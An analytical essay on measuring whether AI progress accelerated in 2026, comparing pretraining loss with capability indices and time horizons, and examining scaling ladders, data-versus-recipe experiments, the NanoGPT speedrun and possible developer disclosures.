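The size of the slowdown this requires depends on how many index points a given fall in loss corresponds to. Suppose the index rises throughout by 14 points a year, which is Epoch AI's rate for reasoning models, and loss falls at the two rates that Cotra and Denain fitted.

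| Assumed value of 0.1 nats | Points a year from lower loss, before and after the bend | Points a year from everything else, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.7, then 4.7 | 13.3, then 9.3 |
| 6 points | 1.3, then 9.4 | 12.7, then 4.6 |
| 12 points | 2.6, then 18.7 | 11.4, then −4.7 |

The last row is close to impossible, because post-training would have to make the models worse every year. A steady index is compatible with the fall in loss only if a 0.1-nat drop in loss raises the index by less than about 9 points. GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o suggests a much larger effect. The lead is 10 points for 0.028 nats, or 36 points per 0.1 nats, and the rate would still be 18 if half the lead came from better post-training.

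A given fall in loss may have raised capability scores less in 2026 than before, for instance because OpenAI had added more code to its training data. A reasoning model may also gain less from a better base model, because it can already work out in writing some of what the better base model would get right immediately.

But OpenAI's scores eventually began to rise faster. The table uses Epoch AI's scores, and the 2026 changes in loss are rough estimates from METR's fitted line.

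| From | To | Fall in loss | Gain in ECI | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 0 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | about 0.03 | 5 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | about 0.09 | 15 | 26 |

The size of the last step is uncertain. The rate would drop to about 21 points a year if measured from GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about 3 points higher than GPT-5.5. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure GPT-6.2 Astra well. Even so, the scores rose faster as the loss fell faster, and much of the mismatch may have been a delay. By April the loss had fallen by only about 0.03 nats, too little to stand out in an index where a single score can be off by 3 points. The industry record could also hide a change at OpenAI while another company held the lead.

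The speed-ups still differ in size, with OpenAI's scores rising perhaps two or three times as fast as before and its loss falling about seven times as fast. METR's two factors can explain this difference without a coincidence. If most of the earlier progress came from better use of tokens and other post-training, and those gains continued at the same pace, even a large acceleration in the base model would speed up overall progress by much less.

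### One series, three shapes

Whether a series bends also depends on the scale of its vertical axis. In an invented example, a developer's models fail half as often each year as the year before.

| Year | Tasks failed | Tasks solved | Tasks attempted per failure | Halvings of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 20 | 3 |
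| 4 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 40 | 4 |

The models rank in the same order in all three columns on the right, and each column can be calculated exactly from the others. Yet the share of tasks solved bends down, the number of tasks per failure bends up, and the number of halvings follows a straight line. An analyst could report a slowdown, an acceleration or steady progress from the same data. None of these scales is the true one. A company that checks every answer by hand may care most about the share solved, while one that lets an agent work unattended cares how long it runs before it fails.

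Analysts choose a scale for the capability measure before they test for a break. Epoch AI, for example, tests the logarithm of METR's time horizons. A break in that trend is therefore a departure from exponential growth in task length, and someone who expected linear growth would put the break at a different date.

The spacing of models on a quality scale can change an estimated trend even when their rankings are stable. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated how fast prices fell for AI models of equal quality, using a scale built from benchmark scores. Zhu then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that test questions may have leaked into training data. The models' rankings barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But the new scale spaced the models differently, and the price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, compared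 with a headline fall of 0.73.

A sharp bend is harder to remove by rescaling than a gradual curve. Suppose capability S depended only on loss L, through some smooth function g. Then

dS/dt = g′(L) × dL/dt

L has the same value just before and just after the bend, so g′(L) is the same too. If the loss starts to fall seven times as fast, the score must start to rise seven times as fast. This holds for any g unless it has a corner at exactly that loss, which would be a remarkable coincidence. A smooth rescaling therefore cannot explain a completely missing bend, and the scores must have depended on something besides loss, as METR proposes. In practice, analysts cannot measure the slopes at the bend itself, so they compare averages over months. If each further fall in loss adds fewer points than the last, the bend in the scores will look milder in those averages.

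### Ceilings and item-response scales

Scores on a single benchmark bend because they have a floor and a ceiling. Suppose a series of models gains 10 ability points every year, and a benchmark follows the S-shaped curve that ECI uses, with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2 per point. Models with abilities of 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170 will score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Progress seems to speed up and then level off, even though ability rises at a constant rate. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to reach this last stage within one to three years.

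Item-response scaling reverses the curve to recover the ability behind each score. It works well in the middle of the range, where one percentage point corresponds to about 0.2 ability points in this example. But a rise from 97% to 98% corresponds to about 2 ability points, so a few lucky answers can look like real progress.

Faulty questions have the opposite effect. If the answer key is wrong for 3% of the questions and every model misses them, two models with true abilities of 170 and 180 will score 95.3% and 96.8%. A formula that assumes a ceiling of 100% will estimate their abilities as 165 and 167. This shrinks a 10-point improvement to 2 points, which is enough to hide a doubling of the rate of progress.

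ECI overcomes the limits of any single test by linking many, as Epoch AI explains, but the links depend on models evaluated on both old and new tests. If there are too few of these models, or they were unusually well prepared for the new tests, the estimated difficulty of the new tests will be wrong. If the estimate is 5 points too high, for example, every model scored mainly on the new tests will be rated about 5 points too high, and the trend will appear to jump when developers switch to those tests.

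Even with perfect data, the spacing of the scale depends on the assumed S-shaped curve. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the difficulty scale in their model can be shifted or stretched uniformly without changing the model's predictions. Neither change can bend a straight line, so a bend is meaningful if the assumed curve is right. If real success rates follow a different curve, correcting the scale will stretch it more in some places than others, which may bend straight lines. ECI and METR's standard time-horizon method both assume an S-shaped curve of this kind, so agreement between them does not rule out a shared error.

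Such errors grow as tests become too easy. METR (2026) reported in March that its time-horizon results increasingly depended on the choice of analysis as models approached the limits of its task set. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. If a 20% correction lowered only the last point of a one-year series, the doubling time would rise from 4 months to about 4.5 months.

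### From a probability to a right answer

Loss is also easier to predict than benchmark scores because calculating it takes fewer steps. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation from loss to benchmark scores for five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Exponentiating it gives the probability. The next step discards everything except the listed answers and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. The model gets the question right if the correct answer has the highest probability.

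For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result of each step tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of the questions at the first step, but for only 40% after the rescaling. The final step weakened the relationship further. Replacing right-or-wrong marking with the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probabilities, did not restore it.

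A model's score on a multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 and the only alternative 0.08, and a larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. The loss on the correct answer falls from 2.30 to 1.61 nats, but the correct answer's share of their combined probability drops from 56% to 44%, so the larger model gets the question wrong. Predicting the score would therefore also require forecasting how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with scale.

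This explains why a bend in loss may not show clearly in a single benchmark. It explains less about ECI, because errors on individual questions partly cancel when an index combines dozens of tests. The largest models in the study also had only about 13 billion parameters and chose answers without first working them out in writing. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, which adds further steps between loss and score.

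### Choosing a measure for a forecast

Loss is the best measure of whether pretraining still responds to compute, because it leaves out post-training. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss is a poor predictor of which abilities will appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase that nobody predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss. Loss can also change for trivial reasons. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could be as capable as any other model.

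A forecaster who wants to predict what next year's products can do needs a capability index, which includes the gains from post-training and longer reasoning. The difference between loss and capability also matters for OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss. If Ivanov's results for open-weight models apply more widely, capping loss alone would at most halve the speed of progress in capability.

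Time horizons suit questions about how much work a user can delegate, but their growth rate is more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human completion times used to calculate them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

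Loss becomes useful again for estimating what a model can do without writing down its reasoning, which matters to anyone who monitors models by reading that reasoning. Because of the correlation draganover describes, OpenAI's 2026 loss figures are more informative about this ability than an index that allows long written answers.

Neither loss nor a capability index is enough to forecast costs. Zhu found that the price per token kept falling while the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens. Suppose two developers each raise their scores by 10 points, one by improving its base model and the other by having its model generate ten times as many tokens. Their customers would pay very different amounts.

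## Which comparisons would separate the causes?

Frontier releases change compute, data, architecture and post-training together. A developer can separate their effects by varying one at a time, and most of the runs needed are small.

### Two recipes at two scales

The smallest useful design has four runs, with an old recipe and a new one each trained at a small and a large scale. The losses in this example are invented.

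| | Small scale | Large scale | Value of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| New recipe | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Value of the new recipe | 0.05 | 0.07 | |

Scaling up lowers the loss by 0.08 nats under the old recipe and by 0.10 under the new one, so extra compute helps more under the new recipe. This holds wherever the unknown floor of the loss lies, because the loss under the new recipe starts lower and falls further, so its reducible part shrinks by a larger proportion.

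Frontier labs in effect publish only the 1.00 and the 0.85. If the small run with the new recipe had reached 0.88 instead of 0.95, scaling up would lower the loss by only 0.03 nats under that recipe, a severe weakening of the scale effect. Outsiders would still see the same drop from 1.00 to 0.85.

Developers are unwilling to pay for the large run with the old recipe, but the previous frontier model can stand in for it if it is close in size to the new model.

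The design needs precise measurements. The difference between the two values of scale combines the noise of all four runs, so if each run has independent noise with standard deviation s, the difference has a standard error of 2s. A difference of 0.02 is then significant at the 5% level only if s is below about 0.005 nats. Capability scores are too noisy for this, since a typical error of 2 points in each score would give a standard error of 4 points.

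Finding the scale at which returns weaken also requires training with the same recipe at more than two scales, because two points cannot show a bend in the trend.

### Forecasts from a ladder of small runs

Developers call such a series a scaling ladder. Each run is several times larger than the last, and the recipe stays fixed. The developer fits a curve such as

L(C) = E + K × C^(−α)

to the small runs, where K sets the size of the reducible part, then extends the curve to the full scale and compares the forecast with the result.

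A miss against this forecast is stronger evidence of a bend than a miss against a line through past releases, because a change of recipe can cause only the latter. The ladder's runs also scatter much less than releases do, so a smaller miss is significant. Suppose five runs, each ten times the size of the previous one, deviate from their curve by about 1% of the reducible loss, and the target is 100 times larger than the largest run. If the floor is known, the same calculation as for the ten earlier runs gives a threshold of about 5.3% of the reducible loss for a miss to be significant at the 5% level. With 0.3 nats of reducible loss remaining at full scale, that threshold is 0.016 nats. The equivalent threshold for OpenAI's published series was about 0.11 nats, seven times as large.

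In the GPT-4.5 example, the reducible loss on web text would have been nearly a fifth higher if returns had weakened than if they had stayed intact. A ladder this precise would easily have detected the difference.

OpenAI made a forecast of this kind for GPT-4. According to its March 2023 technical report, it fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI used the fit to predict the model's final loss on the company's own codebase, and the actual loss closely matched the prediction. For GPT-4.5, the company said only that the loss had met its projections.

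Ladders forecast benchmark scores less reliably than they forecast loss. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted the scores of two open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using small models that together took 1% of the compute. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests and further off on four others. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that scores closely followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases. An unexpected benchmark score at full scale is therefore weak evidence of a bend unless the loss also differs from its forecast.

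Even a missed loss prediction has several possible causes. The extrapolated curve may have the wrong shape or floor, which the developer can partly check by fitting the curve without the largest run in the ladder and predicting that run's loss. A learning rate that suits small models may be wrong for a large one. The developer may have had enough fresh text for the small runs but had to repeat text in the large one. That shortage is a real limit on scaling, but more data would remove it. The run may also have had a fault. Runs at intermediate sizes help distinguish a one-off fault, which affects a single run, from weakening returns, which should produce misses that grow with scale.

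Outsiders can assemble rough ladders from families of open models, each trained with a fixed recipe at several sizes. The online post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three such families, including DeepMind's Gopher and the later Cerebras-GPT. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage, it finds an efficiency gain of more than tenfold without distillation or synthetic data. However, the families also differ in their training text, and some text is closer to what HellaSwag tests.

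### Yearly datasets crossed with yearly recipes

To separate the effect of data from that of the model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings), a researcher has to train each recipe on each dataset. Patel and Han did this in September 2026, using one open recipe and one public dataset for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, and the latest is UltraFineWeb, which software filtered from much larger web scrapes.

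Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations once at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They also drew scaling curves over five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, with at least three runs per point. At each budget, they varied the model size to find the best balance between parameters and data. All runs used the same tokenizer. They compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of their losses. For each newer recipe or dataset, they found how much compute it needed to match the older one's score.

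At 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the data account for about two thirds of the combined gain.

The two gains partly overlap. Multiplying them gives 44-fold, but the measured improvement from the oldest combination to the newest was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. The 15-fold figure is the better estimate of how far public pretraining advanced. It lowers the contribution of two years of such research from 3.5-fold to about 2.5-fold. For OpenAI to have caught up after a lull, its training compute would then have had to grow up to 13-fold instead of ninefold, which still takes less than two years at fourfold a year.

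Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a model effect explains 88% of the variance in the 49 scores. A high percentage leaves more room for interaction than it seems to. In the four-run example above, additive effects explain 99% of the variance, even though the gain from scale is a quarter larger under the new recipe. Patel and Han also have only one run per combination, so they can't tell how much of the remaining 12% is interaction rather than noise.

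The measured effect of training data depends on the choice of test. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, scientific papers and computer code, scored much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks consist of English multiple-choice questions. A programming test could have reversed the ranking.

*measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a post by one of the researchers behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes less to data quality. It estimates that better text at a fixed quantity improved efficiency only two- to fourfold over a similar period, and that much of the apparent progress came from using more text and repeating it less. Repetition is unlikely to explain Patel and Han's larger figure, because at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, their largest runs needed about 6 billion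 tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. However, the two estimates rely on different tests, and the post's estimate depends partly on guesses about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

These results may not hold at the frontier, since GPT-4.5 probably used about 20 million times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han doubt that careful selection of text helps large models as much. For a given model size, frontier developers train on up to 100 times as much data as is compute-optimal, so strict filtering would leave them short of text. Model designs that mainly make large runs possible also show little benefit in small ones. Both effects would shrink data's share of the gains at larger scales.

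Rankings can change within the range that Patel and Han tested. The recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, beat GPT-2's at the four smaller budgets and lost to it at the largest. Patel and Han suspect noise in the benchmarks, since GPT-NeoX's recipe still had the lower loss on one held-out dataset. *DataDecide* (Magnusson et al., 2025) tested such rankings on a larger scale, with 25 datasets. Which of two datasets was better at 150 million parameters matched which was better at 1 billion, a less than sevenfold increase in size, about 80% of the time.

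One of the next steps Patel and Han list is to repeat part of the experiment at a second scale, which would show whether data or model design matters more as compute grows. A developer could do this with four runs, combining the oldest and newest recipes with the oldest and newest datasets. At 10^22 FLOP each, the runs would together use about 0.02% of GPT-4.5's estimated compute.

### A series with a fixed target

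The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition that holds most of the possible causes constant. Entrants train a small language model, with about 124 million parameters, on a fixed dataset until its loss reaches 3.28, and the fastest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips wins. A new record therefore can't be explained by more compute, better data or post-training.

METR used an AI coding tool to classify the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. Techniques that entrants imported directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, techniques they adapted substantially for 3.0, and ideas that originated in the competition for 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records came from a new idea, the optimiser Muon, compared with a third of the later records.

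The early entrants were therefore mostly catching up with published research, so the rate of progress depends on when you start counting. A 31-fold gain over the 22 months of the competition is about 6.5-fold a year. But the starting code trained a model in the style of GPT-2, so *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* counts from 2019 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. The records set in 2024 and 2025 applied several years of accumulated research in a short time, much as gw thinks OpenAI did in 2026. Anyone who took the pace of the competition's first year as normal would have expected too much progress in the second.

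A forum commenter used Quandt's method, which picks the date with the largest test statistic, to look for a break in the series, and posted a summary written by Google's Gemini. The strongest break was at record 12, when an entrant adopted a new software tool for calculating attention. Each doubling of the record number cut training time by 43% before the break (a power-law exponent of 0.80) and by 31% after it (an exponent of 0.53).

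This slowdown is per record, so progress per month could still have sped up. The first 20 records took about eight months, or 2.5 a month, and the next 57 came at about 4 a month. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* reports that the competition has recently sped up. The break test also makes a doubtful assumption, standard in such tests, that noise does not accumulate from one record to the next. Each entrant starts from the previous record's code, so any lucky gain carries over to all later records.

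The speedrun has a clean design but provides little evidence about scale. Its gains look similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and are slightly larger at the smaller size. But some winning changes, such as a carefully tuned learning rate, probably work only at a single size, and the competition's founder, Keller Jordan, expects some of the changes not to scale. Muon did transfer, since the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* estimates that it roughly doubles efficiency. The list of records also leaves out failed attempts, so it shows how much progress entrants made but not how much work each step took.

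A fixed task could also help to test whether AI has sped up research, if entrants logged their hours and compute. The existing evidence is too limited to show this. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR found them no deeper than typical recent human entries, but nobody disclosed how many attempts failed or how much help the agents had. One of the four agents discovered that the code had ignored a setting for months. Dozens of competitors had missed this fault in a small program, so similar faults in a frontier run could easily go unnoticed and be mistaken for weaker returns to compute.

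### What developers could publish without new runs

Frontier developers already hold most of the data that would settle the disputed cases, because they need the same comparisons to plan their runs. Cotra and Denain discuss what further data would help to interpret OpenAI's falling loss, and Raschka wants the same losses plotted against training compute. Three kinds of data would distinguish the main explanations for the fall in 2026:

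| Data | OpenAI caught up after a lull | Its research sped up | It trained on more code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and training dates of each run | Compute jumps in 2026 | Compute grows at its usual pace | Compute grows at its usual pace |
| Dated small runs of each recipe | Efficiency rises steadily through 2024 and 2025 | Efficiency rises faster from about 2026 | Efficiency rises mainly on code |
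| Loss on several kinds of text | Falls on all of them | Falls on all of them | Falls mainly on code |

The small runs would be the most informative. If researchers kept improving the recipe in the years when loss stayed flat across OpenAI's released models, the small runs would show the improvement, whatever happened to the large ones.

Davidson asks companies to publish this kind of data for a different purpose, to judge how fast AI could improve if it took over research while the supply of compute stayed nearly constant. A new recipe's value at the old scale would then matter more than its value at the new one. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold efficiency gains a year refer to the new scale, where companies compare the latest model's compute with what the previous recipe would have needed to match it. Correcting this requires one more number, the new recipe's result with the previous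 model's compute. That result and the old recipe's scaling curve provide the two values in the bottom row of the four-run table.

Measuring loss on the same text would allow comparisons between companies. Ivanov's comparison of open models, which corrected for differences between tokenizers, shows that this is practical. Closed developers would have to run the test themselves or let an evaluator do it. Don't Worry About the Vase calls on Google, Anthropic and every other frontier developer to publish losses. It would prefer comparable losses, but considers the path within each company's own series more important at first. It also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who hopes other companies will follow OpenAI's example. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve four days after the post.

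Developers could also publish results from applying the same post-training to two base models, a comparison that GPT-4.5 lacked. In the scores Lorica cites, o3 is 22 points above GPT-4o, with a similar base model. If the gains from a better base and from reasoning add up, o3's training would have raised GPT-4.5 from 137 to 159. A higher score would mean that reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base model, while a lower score would mean that reinforcement learning and a stronger base partly substitute for each other. OpenAI may have run this test internally but has published no result.

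Forecasts are the one item on the list that a developer must prepare in advance. If it announces only after a run that the loss met expectations, outsiders can't know whether it made other forecasts that failed. It could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast before training starts. This short code reveals nothing about the forecast but would no longer match the forecast if anyone changed it. To prevent selective reporting, the developer would have to publish a hash for every large run and eventually reveal every forecast, including those for models it never released.

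Disclosing this information does commercial harm, though Pachocki judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the harm of disclosing OpenAI's loss values. Compute figures would reveal more, since a competitor that knows both loss and compute can estimate how efficient the training recipe is. Scaling curves would even let it estimate how good the next model will be.

Under Pachocki's proposal for common limits based partly on loss, a developer near a limit would benefit from a worse measured loss. Ivanov leaves open whether companies could raise theirs artificially. Lorica reports Anthropic's related concern that a limit on pretraining would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning. Losses from before any limit takes effect are therefore better evidence about the trend than later ones, unless an outside evaluator checks the measurements.

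Developers can keep their most sensitive figures private and still publish enough to test for a bend. The scaling exponent depends only on ratios of compute, so they need only report each run's compute as a multiple of an undisclosed baseline. OpenAI did this in its GPT-4 report, which charts predicted and actual loss against compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers could see that the forecast held across four orders of magnitude of compute without learning how large the run was.
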